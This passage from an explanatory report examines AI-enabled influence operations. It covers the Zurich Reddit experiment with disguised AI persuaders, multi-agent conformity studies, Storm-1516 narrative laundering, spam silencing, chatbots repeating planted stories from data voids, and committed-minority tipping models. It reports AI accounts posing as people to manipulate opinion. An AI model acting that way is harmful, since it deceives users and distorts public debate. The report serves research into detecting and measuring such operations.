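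The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, the researchers' accounts adopted invented identities, and the system inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation from their past posts to tailor its replies. The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), had presented the work as a way to understand a threat from malicious actors.

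The evidence is weak as well. A delta records that someone said a comment had changed or challenged their view, but not how far the view moved or whether the change lasted. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked others to persuade them, so they are probably more open-minded than most users. Ordinary commenters also choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so comparing them with the AI accounts is not a randomised test of AI against humans. The invented identities make the result harder to interpret, because a false personal story may have persuaded people where the argument did not. The researchers withheld their names and withdrew the draft, so no published paper supports the headline figure.

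The Zurich accounts argued with individual users, so they also did not test how people respond to a false majority. The test does show that people will engage with disguised AI accounts and sometimes credit them with changing their minds. It is still uncertain how much more persuasive the accounts were than people.

### Why numbers can persuade without an argument

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a majority. In informational conformity, a person treats other people's opinions as evidence. In normative conformity, the person wants to meet others' expectations and avoid standing out. Suppose a parent reads in a school's group chat that ten other parents oppose a new vaccination rule. The parent may wonder whether the others know something about the vaccine, or may just not want to be the only one who disagrees. Informational conformity can change the parent's private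 opinion, while normative conformity may change only what the parent writes in the chat.

Informational conformity is often reasonable, but it depends on the others having formed their views independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who judges it is right 60% of the time. If one person says the claim is true, the chance that it is true rises to 60%. If three people independently say so, the chance rises to about 77%, because 0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.77. But if one operator controls all three accounts, they count as one opinion at most, so the chance is no higher than 60%. A reader misled by this false majority would be too confident that the claim is true.

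Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic evidence of conformity. Participants compared the lengths of lines after several other people, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, and many participants sometimes repeated it. According to the research review in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, the effect is strongest with about three people in the majority and weakens when even one other person disagrees with them. Real users in an open forum can voice that disagreement, which makes conformity harder for an operator of AI agents to produce.

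Normative conformity can lead a whole group to misjudge its own opinions, as in white Americans' pluralistic ignorance about segregation in 1968. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one way this could happen in her 1974 theory of the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more of them keep quiet.

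Suppose 100 residents belong to a local online group, and 60 of them support a new homeless shelter. Half of each side posts about it. An operator then adds 30 fake opponents, and a third of the supporters who had been posting stop.

| | Supporters posting | Opponents posting | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| After 30 fake opponents join | 30 | 50 | 38% |
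| After ten supporters fall silent | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| After the platform deletes the fake accounts | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Nobody has changed their mind about the shelter, but apparent support is still ten points lower after the fake accounts are deleted. It would recover if the ten supporters noticed the deletion and started posting again. Public donations fell among Pittsburgh participants who heard that Clinton had won, which resembles the first step of this process.

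### Experiments with several AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can create this kind of pressure. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. The agents shared the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. The content of the discussion was the same in all three groups, so only the number of agents differed.

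Participants who faced several agents moved further towards the agents' position and felt more pressure to agree than those who faced one. Participants who already agreed with the agents became more extreme. But five agents did not move opinions further than three, and more participants in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position. With only about 31 people in each group, the study cannot establish the most effective number of agents, but it suggests that an operator would not steadily gain influence by adding more.

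In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied how many AI agents opposed a participant and when. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each talked with three agents in a group chat over four rounds and reported their opinion and confidence in each round. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed. The gradual-spread condition began in the same way, but one of the two supporters changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. Everyone completed one task about a factual statement and another about values, such as a policy preference.

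On the factual task, the unanimous majority changed participants' opinions fastest and furthest, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than the gradual-spread condition, depending on the round. Midway through, participants who faced the majority were also more confident than those in the minority condition, by 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations. By the end, the gradual-spread condition had overtaken the minority condition by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that watching agents change sides one after another can feel like accumulating evidence, even if the information has not changed.

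The differences were smaller and less consistent on the values task, which is the closer of the two to politics. People seem to use a majority as a guide to facts more than to what they should want. Factual conformity can still do harm, because many political disputes depend on factual claims, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether officials counted the votes correctly.

When agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, many participants inferred that they were coordinating and held more firmly to their original view. Some also became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. A scripted bot network would often show these signs. A swarm whose agents vary their wording and answer objections might avoid them, but no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

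*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) adapted Asch's method for a quiz with 72 students at Heidelberg University. The students answered general-knowledge questions and gave their views on six statements about economic policy. They then answered again after seeing the responses of three bots, which had nicknames and AI-generated profile pictures but offered no arguments. The instructions clearly said that they were bots. The experiment ran in summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

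On factual questions where the bots were unanimous, students' average conformity score was 63.4%. This score is the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer that a student made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. Students earned money for correct answers, and those who had known fewer answers in the first round conformed more. On economic policy, students moved 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position, which is slightly less than half a step when the bots stood two steps away on the five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Whether the bots opposed the students or took a more extreme version of the students' own side made no significant difference.

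The figures may be too high. The students had 20 seconds per question in the first round but 10 in the second, which would encourage them to copy. No group answered twice without bots, so the study cannot show how many students would have changed their answers anyway. When asked at the end to describe the others in their group, 90% of the students did not mention that the others were bots. Giving the bots names and faces may have been enough to make people treat them like people.

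It is hard to know whether disguised accounts would have a larger or smaller effect than openly artificial ones. People have less reason to fear a bot's disapproval than a neighbour's, because a bot cannot shun them, which suggests that accounts that pass as neighbours would exert more normative pressure. But the effect could be smaller on a social network than in a laboratory, where participants have to look at the agents' answers and cannot ask a friend what they think. Social network users can scroll past the posts, and they also see real users who disagree.

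### Mixed networks of people and AI

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, examined how opinions spread when people do not know which members of a network are AI. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read statements from the neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. One network used only people, another an equal mix of people and AI agents, and a third only agents.

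The researchers scored each statement as +1 if it blamed red meat, −1 if it defended it and 0 if it was neutral, and measured polarisation as the variance of the scores. An even split between +1 and −1 would score 1, and full agreement would score 0. After eight rounds, the human network scored 0.45, the mixed network 0.20 and the AI networks 0.36 on average. A low score does not necessarily mean healthy compromise, since statements defending red meat disappeared from the mixed network, leaving only those that blamed it or were neutral.

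Participants had to judge what the group would accept, which makes this the experiment closest to a study of perceived norms. However, the human and mixed networks each ran only once, so the difference between them could be chance. The agents made up half of the mixed network and were told to find what the group would agree on, rather than to promote a view. In the AI-only networks, polarisation was higher when the agents were asked for their own opinions, so the results depend on the operator's instructions.

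An AI agent could also influence discussions it takes no part in, because talking to a chatbot can affect how people later talk to one another. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed them, agreed with them or presented both sides. People whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more during the discussion. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with their partner.

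### Awards from bots on Reddit

A field experiment on Reddit found much less influence, though it tested a simpler kind of contact. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to recent posts and comments between April 2025 and January 2026. Each award came with a short message from an account that looked either human or openly automated. The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morality, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The experiment had nine conditions, including a group that received nothing, and 2,442 observations.

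None of the awards increased how much people posted over the next 12 hours. Recipients of lottery awards from the bot posted less than the group without awards, but this may be a chance result because the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. People were more likely to send a private reply to the account that looked human than to the bot.

The experiment is evidence that a small reward from a bot does not easily change how active people are. It provides little evidence about false majorities, because each person received one award from one account and had no group to conform to. Oda and colleagues excluded political forums, and their bot introduced itself as a bot. They caution that users may not resist more sophisticated schemes that simulate human conversation.

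### Political norms and lasting effects

The experiments differ in what participants judged, in whether they knew that they faced AI, and in how long the researchers followed them.

| Experiment | What participants judged or did | Did they know it was AI? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies; a charity donation | Not told | Up to ten months later |
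| Velez and colleagues | Universal basic income | Yes | End of the eight weeks |
| Song, Tan and colleagues | Two social topics | Yes | After each conversation |
| Lee and Lee | A factual statement and a values question | Yes | End of a half-hour session |
| *Social Conformity to Bots* | General knowledge and economic policy | Yes | Same session |
| Gaubert and colleagues | What a group would agree with about red meat | Not told | Same session |
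| Oda and colleagues | Posting on non-political forums | Yes, for the bot account | Up to five days later |

Some effects of argument last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. In a test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media positively moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations about issues such as housing and immigration could reduce people's confidence in their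 views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it.

An operator would therefore probably have to keep repeating the arguments to hold opinions in place. Agents can do that cheaply, but these experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of their hidden arguments grew over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the arguments received more than twice as many as people with the fewest openings, but they were not more persuaded.

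There is no comparable evidence that apparent majorities have lasting effects, because the group experiments measured opinions only during the session. They also mostly recorded participants' own opinions. To shift a political norm, a false majority would have to change how common people think a political view is among their fellow citizens, and what they are willing to say in front of them. None of the experiments tested whether a crowd of disguised agents did either.

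A direct test would have to expose people to accounts that they took for ordinary users, which users and moderators objected to in the Zurich experiment. Velez and colleagues partly avoided this problem. Their participants had agreed to join a study and knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know which subject the chatbot would argue about. Researchers could do the same on a purpose-built social network and ask participants, weeks later, what they think most people believe.

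## Effects that need no change of mind

An influence operation can affect politics without persuading anyone. It can change which subjects people discuss, drive opponents out of a debate, bury their posts, and put invented stories into AI chatbots' answers. Even an operation that nobody noticed can do harm once a platform exposes it, because politicians and companies can then dismiss real citizens as fakes. Researchers have measured changes in discussion and in chatbot answers much better than they have measured how operations silence people or spread distrust.

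### How an invented story enters the conversation

According to one invented story, Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spent $1.1 million on Cartier jewellery in New York. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* traces how it spread. A site called NetAfrique linked to a video as evidence, and other African sites followed. The first English version appeared as a paid post in the Nation, a Nigerian publication, which several Russian outlets then cited. DC Weekly, a site that looked like an American news outlet, spread the story further.

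Narrative laundering means passing an invented story through intermediaries until real people repeat it as their own. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) describes three stages. The operator first puts the story online (placement), then moves it through sources that look more and more legitimate (layering). Finally, real people pick it up and share it (integration).

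The Cartier story came from a still-active Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the campaign has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. It has spread its stories mainly by paying influencers with large followings to post them. The French government agency Viginum examined 77 of the stories and did not find widespread use of bot networks.

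Warren and colleagues studied 11 stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, in which Zelenskyy and Zelenska bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard or a Bugatti. Because the stories contained odd details, the researchers could track each one by calculating what share of all X posts naming Zelenskyy or Zelenska also contained its keywords. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story appeared, and it is hard to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier".

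They compared each story with its own past, using the model

share of story *i* in week *t* = *aᵢ* + *Bₜ* + error

where *aᵢ* is the story's average share in the four weeks before its release, and *Bₜ* is the average change across all 11 stories in week *t*. They did the same with Google's scores for search interest. They also had a language model classify 40,000 random posts about the couple as supporting the idea that they were corrupt, debunking it, or unrelated.

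| | Posts with a story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with a story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in the week from release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Change one week later | +0.9 points | not significant | +2.5 points |
| Change two weeks later | not significant | not significant | +0.8 points |

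In the week after its release, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X, on average. At the usual volume of 75,000 posts a day, that would be roughly 40,000 posts. Accusations of corruption in general also rose, so the stories did not just replace other accusations. News outlets fact-checked nearly every story, often quickly, but posts that supported the idea of corruption outnumbered fact-checks by more than 27 to one.

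The effect on talk of corruption had disappeared by the following week. An extra 6.8 points in each of 11 weeks raises the average over all 78 weeks by about one point, which is roughly a tenth more talk of corruption than there would otherwise have been. Warren and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have influenced 7–10% of the discussion of its topics throughout the period, since it released about one story a week. However, this assumes that the other stories had as much effect as these 11, which make up 17% of the campaign's known output.

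The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed the conversation in the same week. That assumption is safe for a word like "Cartier" but less so for corruption in general, because an operator could release a story when Ukraine's finances were already in the news.

### Whether talk is a fair measure of influence

A share of the conversation measures prominence, in Linvill and Warren's sense, rather than belief. A post counts towards the 8% whether its author believed the story, doubted it or made fun of it. Debunking seems to account for little of the increase, because posts classified as implying corruption rose almost as much as the keywords did. But in a check against human coders on 299 posts, the classifier found only 58% of those that implied corruption, and it was right about 87% of the posts it flagged.

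Fake accounts may have written some of the posts, but when Warren and colleagues removed the 20% of users with the fewest followers, who are the most likely to be bots, the effects stayed about the same or grew. Google searches also rose, which suggests that real people were interested, though some were presumably checking whether the story was true.

Counting posts has an advantage over the surveys of Twitter users who saw Russian posts in 2016, because a count includes the versions of a story that friends pass on. Someone who hears about the yacht from a friend never sees the original post, so a survey of that kind would treat the person as unexposed.

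Talk may matter most through its effect on politicians. Warren and colleagues cite Twitter research finding that legislators tend to follow the public's choice of subjects rather than lead it, and respond especially to their own supporters. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill argues that an operation can target policymakers who take the conversation as a sign of what people believe. A member of Congress who votes on aid to Ukraine might see accusations everywhere and form a mistaken perceived norm, concluding that voters have turned against the aid even if none has.

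One member of Congress, Marjorie Taylor Greene, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and said that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding a corrupt scheme. The study shows that the campaign changed the agenda on X for short periods, but it did not test whether any legislator misjudged public opinion or voted differently because of the stories.

Other researchers have looked for agenda effects in the news. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates how far quotations from state-sponsored outlets spread into other European media. Russia's Sputnik had more impact overall by this measure than the American-funded RFE/RL, although RFE/RL was ahead in seven countries, including France and Germany. Journalists who repeat a quotation give it a wider audience, but this study also doesn't measure what readers believe.

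Storm-1516 is only indirect evidence about AI agents, because it paid influencers who already had an audience. A swarm of agents could write the same posts, but its personas would first need to gain followers.

### Silencing opponents

An operation can frighten or exhaust people until they stop posting, or bury their posts so that nobody finds them. Both can contribute to the spiral of silence.

In November 2022, an apartment fire in Urumqi, China, killed ten people, and protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions followed. People who searched Twitter for the names of major Chinese cities found pornography, escort advertisements and gambling posts, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*. The spam continued, and DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) identified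 more than 1,000 spam accounts in searches in mid-May 2024 and estimated that the true number was far higher.

It is unclear who runs these accounts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government floods search results with pornography during political unrest, using a pool of 5–10 million old accounts. But DFRLab found that some of the ads led to gambling sites that seemed to be operating, and that betting spam names cities because they have popular teams. Michigan Public (2022) reported that similar bots had been active for at least several weeks before the fire.

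A commercial spammer can bury news of a protest as effectively as a government can. But the number of spam accounts does not show how much news people missed. Measuring that would require samples of search results from before and during the protest, with the share of spam in each.

Harassment targets particular people. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The operators, who probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with government clients, also tried to harass at least three other Chinese political commentators. The models refused to write personal attacks on Li. OpenAI does not report whether any of the targets posted less.

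These cases document attempts to silence people much better than they document the results. Daryl Morey backed down after the attacks over Hong Kong, but his team also had business in China to protect. The Pittsburgh experiment comes closer to measuring withdrawal. Publicity discouraged donations among people who heard that Clinton had won, even though nobody had threatened them. This suggests that an operator may be able to silence some people just by making their view look unpopular.

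To measure the effect of harassment itself, researchers would have to compare how much the targets post before and after an attack with how much similar people who were not attacked post over the same period. They would also need to distinguish people who left the debate from people who moved to a private group or another platform. AI agents could reduce the effort harassment takes by replying to everything a target posts.

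### Planted pages in chatbot answers

A false page can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through retrieval. In training, the developer trains the model on a huge collection of text, and a false claim that appears often in that text may affect the model's answers until the developer retrains it. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question and writes its answer from the pages it finds. A new page can affect retrieval within hours, but only until the search stops returning it.

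Russia's Pravda network, a large set of websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, could get its content into both training data and search results. DFRLab's *State Media* describes it as a global network that circumvents sanctions on prohibited content. Publishing many copies of a story makes it more likely that some end up in training data. If hardly anyone else covers the subject, the copies may also be the main pages that a search returns.

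Asking the same question with web search switched off can help a tester tell whether a model learned a false claim in training or retrieved it through search. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training. A false answer with search switched on is not evidence that the Pravda network has changed the model itself.

Retrieval best explains what happened to James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. Almost 24 hours after it appeared, testers at NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini and AI Overview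 and Microsoft's Copilot about the false claim, and all three repeated it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes the episode to a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. It also notes that Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at chatbots. Developers could not have trained all three systems on the video within a day, so the chatbots almost certainly got the claim from the web. The test shows that chatbots can repeat a planted story while it is new, but it did not measure how often they do so or how many voters saw the answers.

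*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit from the same month, does give rates. For its audit, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned tests of two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
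|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, as a share of answers that repeated it | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether an answer misleads people, because an answer that repeats a claim but says only Russian state media have reported it may leave the reader better informed. The rates apply only to data voids, which GDI chose because models are most vulnerable there. They would probably be much lower for questions about well-covered news.

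Two users could also ask Mistral the same question and get opposite answers. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not captured. Some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry with or without a warning, and others said there was no evidence for it.

GDI also tested Claude with a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to draw a conclusion. One possible explanation is that other sites had already repeated the claims. If so, blocking the original source would come too late once enough other sites had repeated a story.

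### Real opponents taken for bots

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. It said that 200 of them (0.1%) had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Their posts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. X did not say what the other accounts had posted, or how many people had seen any of the posts.

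Linvill used an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots to search for the posts in a Clemson University archive of data from suspended accounts. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it.

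Linvill may have found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, but an earlier investigation by OpenAI also found little response. In June OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose operators made content for posts with the same hashtag. It placed the campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days.

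It is not unusual for a large network to have a tiny audience. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. DiResta also describes how politicians inflated X's count of 200 accounts into a claim that 200,000 accounts were manufacturing opposition to data centres.

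Walker (2026) acknowledges that this opposition was "very real", although the article's headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, suggests otherwise. The article reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in early August, up 12 points since a survey in February and March.

Investors and politicians had been blaming China for months before X's announcement. In May, Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, claimed to have found "two cells" in the state that were working for the Chinese government. The groups he accused were Alliance for a Better Utah, a local non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates. Both denied the claim. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with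 the past decade, not the millions O'Leary had alleged.

O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). The accusation did not end the opposition in Utah. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

Other people had to answer for accounts they did not control. One article the fake accounts shared came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its owner told the Free Beacon that the site had no relationship with the accounts and had not asked for the promotion (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*). Alabama Daily News reported that Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, had repeatedly said that China was partly behind opposition to data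 centres.

Even accurate reports of foreign activity can encourage such accusations. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian posts about data centres and warned that such activity could stall permits. But it told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". Richards found that most of Alethea's examples repeated or reworked the reporting of American journalists and researchers. An American who complains about electricity bills is not speaking for China just because a Chinese outlet has republished a true story about them.

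False accusations that complaints come from bots have the opposite effect on perceived norms from a false majority, because people who believe them will underestimate how many of their neighbours share the complaints. The size of this effect is unknown. The August survey did not measure it, since it preceded X's announcement and asked about data centres, not about whether their opponents were genuine. A better test would ask people, before and after such an announcement, what share of the opposition they think is real.

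The same suspicion appears across the political spectrum. DiResta says some people on the left made a similar mistake about "Russian bots" after 2016. More recently, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced bots supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. The posts therefore gave no evidence that these supporters were fake, though some accounts could still have been bots running on other servers.

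## When a committed minority can replace a convention

The experiments with several AI agents measured how one person responds to an apparent majority. A whole group can also switch, because each person who switches gives the rest another reason to follow. Researchers usually study this with conventions, which are habits people follow mainly because others do, such as which word to use for something. A committed minority consists of members who keep promoting one option whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed members that makes the whole group switch. Fake accounts could act as a committed minority, since their operator can program them never to change their position.

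The critical mass is about 10% in a well-known mathematical model and was about 25% in the best-known experiment with people. Among AI agents, it has ranged from almost zero to a large majority. None of these figures is an estimate for political norms.

### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group settles on a word without anyone in charge. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two names, A and B. Each member of the population knows A, B or both. The same steps repeat many times:

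1. A computer picks two members at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker says a name. A speaker who knows both picks one at random.
3. If the listener already knows that name, both members keep it and drop the other one.
4. If the listener does not know it, the listener adds it and now knows both.

Suppose Ben knows only the name B and hears Ana say "A". Ben now knows both names. He keeps whichever of the two he hears next and drops the other, so if he hears "B", Ana's influence is gone. The group reaches consensus when everyone knows the same single name.

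Committed members always say A and never learn B. Everyone else starts with B. Let *p* be the share of the population that is committed, *a* the share of other members who know only A, *b* the share who know only B, and *m* the share who know both, so that *a* + *b* + *m* + *p* = 1. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the shares change at these rates:

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *ma* + (3/2)*pm*

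d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *mb* − *pb*

One unit of time is a round with as many conversations as members. The term −*ab* covers meetings between people who know only A and people who know only B, after which the listener knows both. The *m*² term covers meetings between two people who know both names and leave knowing only one. The terms *ma* and *mb* give the net effect of meetings between people who know both names and people who know only one.

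The last term of each equation represents the effect of the committed members. They teach A to people who know only B, at rate *pb*. They also make people who know both drop B, either by saying "A" to them or by hearing "A" from them, and these two routes together give the factor of 3/2.

### Just below and just above the threshold

A population stops changing when both rates are zero. This always happens when everyone uses A. Any other resting point has to satisfy

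*z*³ − (2 − *p*/2)*z* + 1 + *p*/2 = 0,

where *z* = *b* + *m* is the share of members who still know B. If *p* is below 0.0979, the equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, and the population gets stuck at the larger one. If *p* is above 0.0979, it has none, so nothing stops the population from moving to A. The critical mass is therefore about 9.8%.

In a population of 1,000 with 90 committed members, just below the threshold, the name A soon stops gaining ground, with about 741 people knowing only B, 120 knowing both names and 49 converted to A. In each round, about 147 people who knew only B still learn A, but about as many others drop A and return to B.

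With 100 committed members, the population at first seems to stall in much the same way. In a numerical solution of the equations, the number of people who know only B takes roughly 70 rounds to fall from 710 to 580, then drops almost to zero in about 30 more. An observer halfway through would see little difference between a campaign about to succeed and one that never would.

These figures do not account for chance. In a finite population, a lucky run of conversations can eventually let even a small minority replace the convention. But Xie and colleagues found that below the threshold, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of population size.

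The smaller solution of the equation is a tipping point. With 90 committed members, it lies where about 566 people know only B and 158 have converted to A. If a news event or a temporary wave of extra accounts pushed the group past that point, everyone would eventually adopt A without a further push. The committed members could then leave, and nobody would have a reason to go back to B.

The 10% figure depends on the model's rules. If only listeners update what they know, the threshold falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes that it can range from 10% to 40% if members differ in how firmly they are committed. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) models conversations in groups as well as pairs. In one of its simulations, where conversations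 often failed to produce agreement, one committed member converted the other 326.

### Groups of people tipped at about 25%

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each participant and a randomly chosen partner saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they did not, though their totals could not fall below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to a new one. Nobody knew how large their group was.

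Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates all began to enter a different one and never stopped. Participants could not tell the confederates from other players. A later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes them as computer bots.

| | Confederates below 25% of the group | Confederates 25–31% of the group |
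|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 5 | 5 |
| Groups in which most participants switched | 0 | 5 |
| Share of participants using the new name at the end | 6% on average | 72–100% |

The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed. With only ten groups, the exact threshold is uncertain.

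People resisted more than the members in Xie and colleagues' model, probably because they remembered more. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of participants' choices by assuming that people used the name they had seen most often in their last 12 or so interactions. The chance that committed members supply at least half of the last 12 names someone has seen is about 2% if they make up 20% of the group, and about 5% if they make up 25%. Each person who switches then shows the new name to others, so a small rise in early conversions can set off a cascade. For large populations, this rule gives a threshold of 24.2% committed members.

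Memory in this model works like a perceived descriptive norm because it is each person's running estimate of what others do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hidden minority can change such an estimate, and behaviour along with it, when people are rewarded for matching others.

The threshold depends on the assumptions here too. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), it rises to 40% if people remember their last 100 interactions. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. If they like the old name twice as much, a committed minority can still win, though by the researchers' calculations it would need to be slightly larger. The researchers stress that 25% is not universal.

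### Populations of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had AI agents play the game. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Two agents at a time each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last few interactions in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, most populations settled on one within 15 rounds.

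Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents tended to settle on the letter M, even though individual agents chose between Q and M about equally in their first interaction. The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time.

This bias strongly affected the critical mass. In populations of Llama 3 70B, a committed minority of 2%, about one agent in 48, could replace the weaker letter. In populations of the older Llama 2 70B, 67% of agents had to be committed to replace the stronger letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

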